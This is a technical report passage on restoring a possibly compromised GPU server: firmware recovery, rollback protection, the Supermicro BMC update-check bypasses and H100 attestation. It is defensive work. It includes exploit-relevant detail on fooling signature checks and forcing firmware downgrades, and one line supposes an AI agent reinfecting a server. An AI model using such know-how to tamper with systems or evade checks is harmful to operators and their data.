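In 2014, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested whether one virtual machine could recover data that another had left in GPU memory. They found that the memory was zeroed only in some configurations, as a side effect of ECC and not for security. Designers of secure systems responded by moving the cleaning out of the host's control. HETEE, a research design published in 2020, uses a separate controller to clean GPUs when they move between ordinary and confidential jobs.

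Newer GPUs had the same problem in local memory, the small, fast memory that groups of GPU threads share while they run. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, an attack that reads whatever the previous program left in local memory. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or about 181 MB over one query to a 7-billion-parameter language model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

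The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple fixed it in its newest chips at the time, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches for some products. AMD announced a driver mode that clears local memory between processes but left it off by default, so an operator who relies on ending processes to clear an AMD server has to check that the mode is on. Cutting power completely removes this leftover data from any GPU.

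### Late launch: a measured start without a reboot

Rebooting gives a CPU a clean start, but some processors can also begin a new measured start while the machine is running. This is called late launch, and it lets a trusted program start on a machine whose operating system may be hostile. Intel offers it as part of Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which works as follows:

1. The running operating system places two pieces of code in memory: the program to be launched, often a hypervisor, and a small module signed by Intel. It then issues an instruction called SENTER.
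2. The other processor cores stop and wait, and the processor blocks interrupts so that no other code can step in.
3. The processor copies Intel's module into protected internal memory and checks its signature.
4. The processor resets the TPM registers reserved for late launch to zero and extends one of them with the module's hash. After an ordinary reboot these registers hold all ones, and software cannot imitate the reset that SENTER performs.
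5. The module checks the machine's configuration, including the protection of the new program's memory from other devices. It then records the program's hash in the TPM and starts it.

AMD's instruction, SKINIT, is simpler. The operating system supplies a loader of up to 64 KB. The processor puts itself into a known state, blocks interrupts, shields the loader's memory from other devices, sends the loader to the TPM for hashing, and then jumps to the loader. In both designs, a hostile operating system can prevent the launch, but it cannot launch a different program and get the same register values.

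Late launch does not clean the whole machine. In 2009, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska attacked Intel's version through system management mode, a highly privileged processor mode whose code comes from the start-up firmware. That code stays in place during the launch and could tamper with the new program afterwards. Intel's remedy was a monitor that confines this code, but the machine's firmware has to support the monitor. The GPUs also keep running during the launch, so the new program has to reset them.

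NVIDIA's nearest equivalent to late launch is the startup of the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues describe how the driver puts the firmware in ordinary host memory and sends the Foundation Security Processor its address, hashes and signatures. The security processor copies the first piece of firmware before checking it, so the host cannot swap the code after the check. That first piece then loads and checks the rest. A hostile host can request or withhold this startup but cannot substitute its own firmware. The main difference from late launch is that the check relies on a processor that has been running since the GPU's last reset, so a compromise of that processor would persist through the startup.

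Researchers have tried to build a closer equivalent in software. SAGE, a 2023 design that Gu and colleagues cite, uses a protected area inside an Intel CPU to verify code on the GPU while the machine is running. It relies on how quickly the GPU answers a challenge, so it is more useful when the GPU's own security hardware can't be trusted.

### Resets that do not wait for detection

All of these resets assume that someone has noticed the intrusion. An operator can also restart machines on a schedule, whether or not they look suspicious. Castro and Liskov developed this approach, called proactive recovery, for services that run as identical copies on several machines. In their system from 2000, a hardware timer that the machine's software cannot stop periodically interrupts each machine. The machine then restarts from code it cannot overwrite, replaces the keys it shares with the others, and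 compares its data with theirs to repair any differences. The service can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines are compromised within any one window of time, whose length depends on how often the machines restart.

CIDER, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2019 for small connected devices, lets a remote operator decide when a device restarts. Each device has an authenticated watchdog, a timer that resets the device unless it receives a fresh signed ticket from a server the operator controls. Malware on the device cannot forge a ticket. If the operator stops sending tickets, the device restarts within a known time into a small trusted program, which can install patched firmware before anything else runs. An intruder who blocks the network, which would stop an ordinary remote reset command, therefore triggers the reset. On a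 GPU server, a separate controller with its own power switch could do the same job, but software on the host or a suspect BMC could not.

*Resilient and Secure Programmable System-on-Chip Accelerator Offload* (Gouveia, Sheikh and colleagues, 2024) describes Samsara, a system that restarts parts of a chip while the rest keeps working. It is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an operator can reconfigure after manufacture. Several copies of an accelerator, called tiles, receive the same request, and a controller accepts an answer when a majority agree. If a tile disagrees or responds too slowly, the controller erases it and loads a replacement. The controller can also replace tiles on a schedule, which helps against an intruder who has not yet produced a wrong answer.

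Replacing one tile took 99.89% less time than rebooting the whole board, making it about 900 times as fast. The comparison used unencrypted configuration files and different measuring tools for the two cases, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Running three tiles instead of one added 1,054 clock cycles to each request, which is 10.54 microseconds at the board's 100 MHz, although the paper gives the figure in milliseconds.

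Samsara fails if an intruder takes over the controller, because the controller decides when to replace tiles. An earlier paper on the design, *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023), calls for the controller to be fixed hardware because it shares a chip with the parts it oversees. The prototype did not meet that requirement, since its controller was software running on the FPGA. Gouveia and colleagues suggest that connected GPUs could take the place of tiles, but they did not test this.

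Scheduled resets limit how long code in working memory can last. If the operator resets everything that holds such code every T hours, an intruder who gets in once at a random moment keeps control for at most T hours, and for T/2 on average. The limit says nothing about an intruder who can get in again. Suppose the original flaw is still open and reinfection takes d hours after each reset, where d is less than T. The intruder then controls the machine for this share of the time:

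share = (T − d) / T = 1 − d/T

If the server is reset daily and reinfected five minutes after each reset, the intruder controls it 99.7% of the time. Hourly resets only lower this to 92%. The operator would have to reset the server every ten minutes to cut it to 50%. An AI agent that automatically retries known routes could reinfect the server even sooner.

Frequent resets also reduce the time a GPU server is available for work. The eight GPUs have 640 GB of memory, which takes about a minute to refill if storage supplies 10 GB a second, and the server needs several more minutes to start. If the whole process takes ten minutes, a daily reset takes up 0.7% of the server's time and an hourly one takes up 17%.

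A scheduled reset is more useful if the restart also removes something the intruder needs. Castro and Liskov's machines replace their keys, CIDER can install a patch, and Samsara can load a different version of a tile that may not share the old one's flaw. For the eight-GPU server, the useful changes are a patched driver and new credentials, though none of these measures removes code in flash memory.

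## Restoring firmware from a protected copy

An intruder's code in flash memory survives every reset, so the operator has to overwrite it with a copy of the firmware that the intruder could not change. Some server parts can do this automatically at power-on, while others can only block startup.

The main guidance on the subject is NIST's Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). It covers protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them. The public draft, Regenscheid (2017), has the same three-part structure and gives each duty its own root of trust:

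- **Protection** depends on a root of trust for update, which holds the vendor's public key and the code that checks signatures. Every firmware change has to pass through it, unless a person at the machine authorizes the change by hand.
- **Detection** depends on a root of trust for detection, which checks the firmware before it runs. An attack that corrupts the firmware must not also corrupt this root of trust or the information it checks against. A hash stored beside the firmware in the same writable flash would fail this test, because an intruder could change both.
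- **Recovery** depends on a root of trust for recovery, which puts back an authentic version of the code and its settings.

One chip can perform all three duties, and a part with no root of trust can rely on another part's. The draft calls a server "protected" if its essential parts meet the protection rules, even if none of them can repair itself, and "resilient" only if they meet all the rules. A vendor's claim to follow SP 800-193 may therefore mean only that the firmware is hard to change.

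The draft also makes an exception for programmable logic chips that cannot check signatures, allowing them to use simpler hardware checks that detect a failed load. These checks catch accidental damage, but an intruder's design that loads correctly would pass.

### The recovery sequence

Suppose that the eight-GPU server has a root-of-trust chip on its motherboard, with connections to the flash and reset lines of the BMC and the host processors. The intruder has altered the BMC's firmware. In a typical design, the chip does the following when power returns:

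1. It starts from its own ROM, checks its own firmware, and holds the BMC and host processors in reset so that they cannot run any code.
2. It takes control of the BMC's flash and reads the firmware image.
3. It checks the image's signature against a key that the intruder could not replace, and compares the image's version with the lowest version it accepts.
4. If either check fails, it checks the protected copy in the same way and writes that copy over the altered image.
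5. It checks the result and releases the BMC from reset. It then repeats the process for the host's UEFI firmware and releases the host processors.
6. While the server runs, it blocks unauthorized writes to the flash. If the BMC or UEFI does not report a successful start within a set time, the chip restarts it from the protected copy.

The reset in the first step is essential because code already running on the BMC could interfere with the check or change the flash afterward. Memory vendors offer another defence against such later changes: secured flash chips that, according to Electronic Design, can authenticate the data at every read.

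Automatic recovery can destroy evidence. When a technician unplugs the server to clear the BMC's working memory, recovery runs as soon as power returns and may overwrite the only copy of the intruder's firmware. Regenscheid recommends that recovery systems keep the attacked image where practical. If the server does not keep it, the technician should copy the contents of the flash chips before reconnecting the power.

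The chip replaces only firmware that fails its checks. If the intruder installed an older, validly signed version and the chip does not enforce a minimum version, the chip will leave that version in place. The operator then has to force a recovery, which the guidelines allow through an authorized mechanism.

The protected copy may be out of date. Regenscheid warns of an "attack/recovery cycle", in which recovery reinstalls the version that the attacker exploited. The operator should therefore install the patched version immediately after recovery, before reconnecting the server to any network the intruder might use.

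### Differences between the parts

The flash memory that holds the host's UEFI also holds settings, such as the boot order and whether secure boot is on. The operator may legitimately change these settings, so a signature on the code cannot cover them. Restoring the code may therefore leave the intruder's settings in place, and the operator should reset them to factory defaults and re-enter the approved values. Regenscheid says devices should protect the stored defaults at least as well as their code.

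The BMC should be restored first because it starts before the host and often installs the firmware for other parts. It needs a factory reset as well as a new image, because its flash also holds user accounts, network settings and sometimes scripts. If the operator keeps the old configuration, an account the intruder added will remain. The reverse happened in the Cloudborne test, where the added account was removed but the altered firmware remained.

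The GPU has start-up firmware in flash on its own board. The boot ROM can reject an altered image, but restoring the original requires a second copy and a component that can write it to the flash. The motherboard's root-of-trust chip may not be connected to this flash. NVIDIA's *Version 1.1.0* release notes for the DGX H100 list an external root of trust for the GPU tray, separate from those for the BMC and the host's UEFI.

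**Driver-loaded GPU firmware** has no permanent copy on the GPU to repair, so a clean driver package takes the place of the protected copy. The operator should get it from NVIDIA and check its hash on a machine the intruder never reached. The operator should also check the package's version, because an older one may carry a valid signature.

### Which designs can restore an image

The table compares what several designs do when an image fails its check.

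| Design | Where the check runs | Can it restore the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform firmware resilience chip | A separate chip connected to the flash and reset lines | Yes, for the flash chips it can reach |
| Secured flash memory | The flash chip itself | Yes, by switching to a second copy, according to its vendor |
| Intel Boot Guard with UEFI recovery | The host processor, then the first part of UEFI | Boot Guard can only refuse; UEFI recovery code can restore the rest if it is intact |
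| OpenPRoT | Open firmware for a separate root-of-trust chip | Intended, but its specification does not yet describe how |
| Caliptra | A block inside a processor or accelerator | Not alone; another component has to supply a good image |
| NVIDIA's external root of trust | Separate chips for the BMC, UEFI and GPU tray | NVIDIA's component lists do not settle this |

Platform firmware resilience chips come closest to the full sequence. Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* describes one built on an FPGA. Lattice argues that nothing can bypass the chip because it controls the order in which the server's parts receive power. The chip can also switch to a clean copy of its own configuration if it finds the active one altered. These are the vendor's claims, and the FPGA protects other boards only by communicating with their own roots of trust. Microsoft's Project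 Cerberus is a similar design, and TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021) diagrams its boot, recovery and update sequences separately.

A separate chip adds cost, so some designs use the host processor instead. *Signed Recovery* describes this approach for UEFI. Signed updates and Intel BIOS Guard protect the flash. Boot Guard and a later check detect changes, and recovery code in EDK II, an open-source UEFI implementation, restores the image. That recovery code starts out in the same flash as the firmware it repairs, so it is useful only if the attack left it intact. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* notes that processor microcode protects only a limited part of the machine, so many customers add a separate chip.

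OpenPRoT and Caliptra are open designs, so outsiders can inspect them. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* restates NIST's three duties, but in mid-2026 its sections on recovering the root-of-trust chip and the devices connected to it contained only "TBD". An operator cannot yet treat compliance with OpenPRoT as evidence that a server will repair itself.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra in 2022 to be built into larger chips. Its ROM checks the signature and version of Caliptra's own firmware, and Caliptra then measures the firmware of the chip around it. Caliptra has no flash of its own. In the second generation, another component, such as the BMC, can send it a replacement image through a standard recovery interface. Caliptra checks the image before running it, so the sender doesn't have to be trustworthy, but a compromised BMC could still withhold the image.

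NVIDIA's external roots of trust are harder to assess. The *Version 1.1.0* notes list the same firmware version for the chips that protect the BMC and the host's UEFI, so a flaw in that version could affect both. A component list cannot show whether these chips restore a rejected image or only stop the component from starting. Before an incident, an operator who depends on automatic recovery should ask NVIDIA for the documented behaviour or test it on a spare machine.

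### Why a valid signature is not enough

Regenscheid distinguishes an authentic update, which the manufacturer has signed, from an authorized one, which the machine's owner has approved for installation. An intruder with administrator rights has the owner's authority and can download authentic images from the manufacturer's website, and can therefore roll the firmware back to an older version.

Chips can prevent this with a counter made of fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Each image carries a security version v, and the fuses hold the lowest acceptable version m. The chip runs an image only if:

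signature is valid and v ≥ m

Suppose releases A and B both have security version 3, and release C, which fixes a serious flaw, has version 4. While the chip's minimum accepted version is 3, it accepts all three releases, so an intruder can replace C with B even after the operator has patched the server. Once the chip raises the minimum to 4, neither A nor B can run on it again.

Raising the counter too early can leave a machine unable to start. If m rises to 4 while the protected copy is still release B, any damage to C leaves the chip with no image it can accept. The server should first start successfully with C, then replace the protected copy, and only then raise the counter.

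A counter also prevents operators from returning to the previous version, which is often the quickest remedy when new firmware contains bugs or fails to work with an installed driver. Regenscheid requires update systems to be able to block an unauthorized return to a version with a known weakness, but lets them offer an authorized rollback, for example one that requires a person at the machine. If fuses enforce the minimum version, though, even the owner cannot lower it.

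NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists such a restriction for HGX Hopper boards, which hold the GPUs in servers like this one. NVIDIA does not support rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use Secure AI, its confidential computing product. The note gives no reason. Fuses may block the older firmware, or NVIDIA may simply not have tested the change. Only a technical block would stop an intruder from rolling back the firmware.

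An operator might want to avoid a particular release because of a fault. According to the same page, firmware 1.6.0 can make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, which extends confidential computing to several connected GPUs. NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 instead. An operator who finds a comparable fault in 1.8.0 would have to wait for a newer release.

Routine updates can take a server past this limit. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* release for the DGX H100 and H200 includes GPU tray package 1.8.1, which appears to use the same numbering. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set a similar limit for a network card, with no support for versions before 40.45.1020. However, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade, which an intruder with the operator's access could also use. The operator should therefore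 find out which components accept a forced downgrade.

During a recovery, the operator may need to update hundreds of machines quickly. It is safer to try the new firmware version on a few of them first, with the real driver and workload, because the change may be permanent.

### The Supermicro BMC flaws

A signature check is reliable only if the code that decides which bytes to check is correct. A series of flaws in BMC firmware from the server manufacturer Supermicro shows how difficult that code can be to get right.

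When an administrator uploads new firmware, the BMC is supposed to verify it before writing it to flash. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains how this worked. Ivanov is a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly. The BMC took the public key from its current firmware and the signature from the uploaded image. It then read a table in the image that listed the regions of the firmware, hashed the signed regions one after another, and compared the result with the signature:

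digest = H(region₁ ‖ region₂ ‖ … ‖ regionₙ)

The checker identified region₁, region₂ and so on using a table from the image it was checking. An attacker could therefore supply a table that pointed the checker to genuine Supermicro code while the BMC would later run something else. The signature would still be valid, because it proved only that the genuine code was somewhere in the file.

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro announced a fix in January 2025. The fix limited where the table could place regions and which regions it could mark as signed. It did not ensure that the checker used the genuine table, so Binarly could still get altered firmware accepted. Supermicro confirmed the bypass as CVE-2025-7937.

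Binarly then found the same kind of error (CVE-2025-6198) in separate code on another motherboard, the X13SEM-F, which Supermicro advertised as having a BMC root of trust. The check ran in an environment isolated from the BMC's main operating system, but this did not help because the check still relied on the image's own table.

The reported attack bypassed the root of trust without breaking its cryptography. When the BMC started, the root of trust checked the bootloader but not the operating system kernel that the bootloader started. Once an altered kernel had passed the flawed update check and been written to flash, it ran at every start. Binarly confirmed this on a real board, and the researchers could also install an older firmware version on it.

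Supermicro's next fixes failed too. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports that the company required the table to be at a fixed location, but the code did not properly check that the signature covered the table it had used. On the X12STW-F board, the new version also removed the restrictions from the first fix. Both boards again accepted firmware that Binarly had altered, and Supermicro issued two more identifiers.

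| Public disclosure | Flaw | Board tested by Binarly | What remained wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | The image's table controlled what the checker examined |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | The fix restricted the table's entries but accepted a substitute table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | Separate code made the same error, and the root of trust did not check the kernel |
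| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | The fix checked the table's position but not whether it was signed |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | The fix did not match the table in use to the signed one |

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates CVE-2025-12007 at 7.2 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing a malicious firmware image, but this requirement offers little protection if the intruder already had those rights.

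Supermicro confirmed each of Binarly's findings and released fixes for the last two flaws in January 2026. It disagreed with Binarly, at least in part, about an earlier problem in which test keys validated some parts of the firmware during start-up, saying that additional code authenticated the image with production keys. Ivanov answered that CVE-2025-6198 showed such code could also fail, so every step needed to be secure.

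Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 versions and concluded that Supermicro had finally fixed the update check. On the X12STW-F, the code now confirms that the signature covers the table it reads. On the X13SEM-F, the permitted layout is so restricted that an attacker cannot change the table or the main firmware without changing the digest.

Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so older, vulnerable images still carry valid signatures. The new code rejects these images because it no longer allows regions where theirs are located, which is a less direct defence than a version counter. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro also put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the isolated environment. An intruder with full control of that operating system could bypass the check.

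Because of that second weakness, if an intruder had administrator rights on a BMC while it ran a vulnerable version, the operator has to assume that the BMC's firmware may have been altered. If the operator then sends the fixed version to that BMC, any altered firmware would handle the installation. It could discard the new image and still report the new version number.

### Choosing how to write the new firmware

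The operator can write new firmware through the host or the BMC, program the flash chip directly, or replace the board. The best choice depends on which component would deliver the update and whether the part receiving it independently verifies the image.

Updating through the host is convenient and may be the only option for some drives and network cards. The operator should first restore the host's UEFI and start the machine from clean media, because altered software on the host could fake the update. Regenscheid notes that the component distributing an update need not be trusted if the receiving part verifies the update. But an untrusted distributor could still withhold the update or substitute an older signed version, so the operator needs separate evidence of which firmware version the part is running.

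Updating out of band means sending firmware through the BMC, without relying on the host's operating system. This works well for large numbers of servers once the BMC is clean. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a single bundle for the DGX H100 motherboard tray that covers the host's UEFI, external roots of trust, PCIe switches, power supplies and logic chips. The bundle does not update the BMC, the component most in doubt, unless the operator adds a force option.

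NVIDIA's *Updating BMC EROT on the Motherboard Tray* shows that the BMC also delivers updates to the external root of trust that checks it. The new version takes effect only after someone cuts mains power. Until then, the old version continues to check the BMC, and any flaw in that version remains unpatched.

Some out-of-band updates still require the host to be on. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note, Dell's BMC does not list the HGX H100 board when the server is off, so an update to the board can fail. NVIDIA likewise tells DGX operators to turn the system on before updating the motherboard tray. To keep suspect software from running during the update, the operator can remove the host's drives or start the host from clean media.

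On larger systems, the order of updates matters too. For a GB200 NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA's instructions are to update the bundle containing the BMC and its external root of trust first, then the logic chips, the start-up firmware and finally the switch's operating system, power cycling the tray after each component. Even on a single DGX H100, NVIDIA estimates that updating the CPU tray from the previous release to version 25.12.2 takes about 85 minutes by one method.

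Programming a flash chip directly avoids the server's own software. A technician disconnects the power, attaches an external programmer to the chip, saves the old contents as evidence, writes the new image, and reads it back to compare. This is the strongest way to restore a suspect BMC that no external root of trust can repair. It is slow, and a mistake can ruin the board. The technician needs a complete image in the right format and has to preserve board-specific data, such as serial numbers and network addresses, without preserving the intruder's settings. An external programmer usually cannot reach firmware stored inside another chip, such as a root of trust.

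Replacing the board also makes sense if the manufacturer will not supply a suitable image or the technician cannot reach the flash. A replacement GPU has a different device key, so the verifier will identify it as a new device.

For the eight-GPU server, where the intruder controlled the host and may have reached the BMC, a reasonable plan is to program the BMC's flash directly and then use the clean BMC to update its root of trust, the host's UEFI and the GPU tray. The operator can then cut mains power to activate those updates, start the host from clean media, and update the drives and network cards. There may still be no independent way to check the firmware of a few parts, such as the power supplies, and the operator has to decide whether the model weights are valuable enough to justify replacing those parts.

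## Booting the accelerator and checking its attestation report

After writing new firmware to the eight-GPU server, the operator still needs evidence that the GPUs are running it. An H100 can provide better evidence than the host's tools because it checks its firmware as it starts and then signs a list of what it loaded. To judge that evidence, the operator needs to know what checked each piece of firmware, which key signed the list, and what the list leaves out.

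### How a Hopper GPU starts

According to NVIDIA, the Hopper generation added an on-die root of trust and measured boot to older protections such as encrypted firmware. On a Hopper GPU, each stage of the boot chain checks the next.

| Stage | Where its code comes from | What checks the code |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, on boards that have one | Its own ROM and flash | Its own ROM |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | ROM in the GPU, then firmware in flash | Its ROM and, if present, the external root of trust |
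| First mutable code of the GPU System Processor (GSP) | The driver package | The FSP |
| Main GSP firmware | The driver package | The first mutable code |

The external root of trust is Microchip's CEC1736 controller. Gu and colleagues report that this controller and the FSP's boot ROM both authenticate the FSP's firmware. They take the order of the boot chain from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. An intruder would have to defeat both checks to run altered FSP code, although a stolen NVIDIA signing key might defeat both at once.

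The FSP finishes its own start-up before the host loads the GPU driver. The driver then asks the FSP to start the GSP, in the exchange described earlier. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel's documentation, describes this request as a single message. The message includes the SHA-384 hash of the first mutable code, which is the first replaceable code that the GSP runs, along with the code's signature and a 3,072-bit RSA public key for checking that signature.

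The host supplies the public key, so an intruder could sign altered firmware with their own key, send the matching public key, and pass the signature check. The FSP must therefore also compare the key with one it already trusts, presumably using a hash stored in its ROM or fuses. The kernel documentation does not describe that comparison.

Earlier Ampere GPUs also check signatures, but they start through SEC2, the Secure Processor, and the driver has to manage several stages of code itself. If measured boot arrived only with Hopper, operators of Ampere GPUs have less evidence to examine afterwards and have to rely more on reflashing.

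### What changed on Blackwell, and where the sources disagree

According to the kernel documentation, Blackwell GPUs use the same chain from the FSP to the GSP, without involving SEC2. Gu and colleagues concluded from NVIDIA's own driver that, from Blackwell onward, the GSP can also start through SEC2. Both accounts may be right, because the kernel documentation describes Nova, a newer open-source driver that may use only one of the available routes.

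The sources also disagree about which processor produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA conference talk, but SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for security, since both processors are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but an operator who suspects a flaw in one of the processors needs to know whether that processor also signs the report.

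Blackwell changed the GPU's connections more than its start-up. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. They also describe an option to encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, so the GPU can exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine. Without that option, software must encrypt the data and place it in a shared buffer. Support for the hardware option has lagged. According to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell both still used shared buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

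NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that checking a single Blackwell GPU works exactly as it does on Hopper. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier returns, still names only Ampere and Hopper as architectures that can pass. The list is probably out of date, because a sample result from Intel (2026) shows two Blackwell GPUs passing. Red Hat (2026) describes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as NVIDIA's third with confidential computing. Operators should not assume that Rubin's boot chain is the same.

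### A signing key that depends on the firmware

Altered firmware could write the approved hashes into its own report. To prevent this, the GPU derives the report's signing key partly from the firmware it has loaded.

The general method is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, which also publishes the TPM standard. Each chip contains a secret u that no other chip shares. When the chip starts, code in ROM hashes the first mutable code, F, and computes a new secret:

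s = HMAC(u, H(F))

HMAC hashes an input together with a secret key, so nobody can compute s without knowing u. The ROM code then blocks access to u until the next reset and passes s to F. The chip generates its attestation key pair from s by a fixed procedure, so the same firmware on the same chip always produces the same pair.

Suppose that an intruder has a stolen signing key and gets the chip to run altered code F*. The ROM code now computes:

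s* = HMAC(u, H(F*))

Because H(F*) differs from H(F), s* has no usable relation to s, and the key pair changes too. The altered code can read s* but cannot recover u from it, and it cannot compute s without u. It can still put approved hashes in its report, but it can only sign the report with the wrong key.

The verifier detects unapproved firmware F* by checking the attestation key's certificate. The chip signs this certificate with its permanent identity key and includes a firmware ID, which is the hash of the code that produced the attestation key. If F* presents the old certificate, the report's signature does not match the key in that certificate. If F* presents a new certificate, the firmware ID is H(F*), which nobody has approved. This check works only if F* cannot use the permanent identity key itself.

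Gu and colleagues' account of the H100 fits this pattern. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and "specific firmware measurements", and the identity key signs the certificate. They do not give NVIDIA's formula or list the measurements it uses, but NVIDIA's verifier checks that the firmware ID in the certificate matches the one in the report.

This method also helps with recovery. If a flaw in old firmware let an intruder copy the attestation key, installing a patched version of the measured code gives the same chip a new key. The verifier then has to reject the certificate for the old key. Legitimate updates also change the key, so the operator's inventory should identify each GPU by its permanent identity. An intruder who extracts u can compute the key for any firmware version, so a firmware update can't fix that compromise.

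### SPDM, the protocol that carries the report

To request certificates and measurements from a device, most of the industry uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the standards body DMTF. The requester asks which versions and algorithms the device supports, fetches its certificates, and sends a random number. The device, or responder, returns signed measurements that include the number. The two sides can also agree on secret keys for an encrypted session, and the device signs its half of that exchange. Host software that carries the messages can block them but cannot join the session.

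On an H100, the requester is part of the driver and the responder runs on the GSP. They agree on a master secret before the main GSP firmware starts. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the driver and GPU then derive from that secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines that move data.

SPDM standardizes the message format and exchange but leaves much of the messages' content to the manufacturer, so a device can support SPDM and still measure only a small part of its firmware.

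### One verification from start to finish

Suppose the operator wants to check one of the server's eight H100s. Intel's software for collecting attestation evidence requires confidential computing mode, so the operator turns that mode on and resets the GPU. A confidential virtual machine then starts with a clean driver. The verifier runs on a separate machine that the intruder never reached.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the virtual machine. The driver passes it to the GPU.
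2. The GPU returns a report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. It signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces it with its own copy. It then checks that each certificate's signature leads back to that root.
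4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Each request contains its own nonce, which stops an intruder from replaying an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature, its nonce and the firmware ID.
6. The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS versions in the report to download two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA. It checks their signatures against another root certificate that it holds locally.
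7. The verifier compares the measurements. If R is the set of record numbers that have reference values, mᵢ is the measurement in record i, and Aᵢ is the set of values allowed there, the GPU passes if mᵢ ∈ Aᵢ for every i in R.
8. If every check succeeds, the operator applies its own rules and can then mark the GPU as ready to run programs.

In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain does not expire until 31 December 9999. The revocation check is therefore important, because revocation is the only practical way for NVIDIA to withdraw trust in a GPU if someone extracts its key.

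The verifier chooses reference values to match the version in the report. An intruder could therefore install an older, validly signed VBIOS with a known flaw and still pass, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference values for that version. To catch this, the operator has to set its own minimum version and check the reported version against it.

The operator should also check the device ID against its inventory. Otherwise, an intruder could forward the nonce to a healthy GPU in another server and return that GPU's report. A single nonce can cover several GPUs, as in Intel's sample, so the operator should also check that all eight IDs differ.

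| What the intruder tries | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Replay a report from before the intrusion | The nonce is wrong |
| Change a hash in a signed report | The signature fails |
| Run altered first mutable code | The signature or firmware ID does not match |
| Run altered GSP firmware with a stolen signing key | A measurement differs from its reference value |
| Supply false certificates | The chain does not lead to the verifier's own root |
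| Send a report from another GPU | The device ID is not the one in the inventory |
| Install an old signed version | The operator's own minimum version |
| Change the GPU driver on the host | Nothing in the GPU's report |

NVIDIA's verifier also returns whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging features are disabled. The operator should require both. If a comparison fails, the operator should investigate before scrapping the GPU, because some mismatches have harmless causes.

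A confidential virtual machine can use all eight H100s at once only in Protected PCIe mode. Gu and colleagues say this mode requires at least VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01, driver 570 and CUDA 12.8. Their server had an older VBIOS, so they tested one GPU at a time.

### Adding the host's report

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because NVIDIA's verifier compares what it calls driver measurements. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed with a modified kernel driver loaded. The reply explained that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

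That omission is serious because the driver holds the session keys. An altered driver could start genuine firmware, pass on a genuine report, and then copy the model weights before encrypting them for the GPU, so evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side.

A CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can sign a report on a confidential virtual machine's initial contents, which usually include the start-up code and kernel. The driver may load later from a disk image, so the code covered by the report also has to check the disk. It can do this with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes as the system reads it.

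Intel's Trust Authority, an online verification service, can combine the two reports. Software in the virtual machine collects a TDX report and evidence from up to eight GPUs. Intel verifies the TDX report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, which returns a signed result. Intel checks the signature and includes NVIDIA's result in its own signed response.

The operator needs both reports because the CPU's report establishes that approved software started in the virtual machine, and that software then obtains the GPU's report and holds the encrypted session with the GPU. If the driver is not approved, a genuine GPU report gives little assurance about what happens to the data. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the virtual machine as a critical part of the GPU's trusted computing base, and list many published attacks on both TDX and SEV-SNP.

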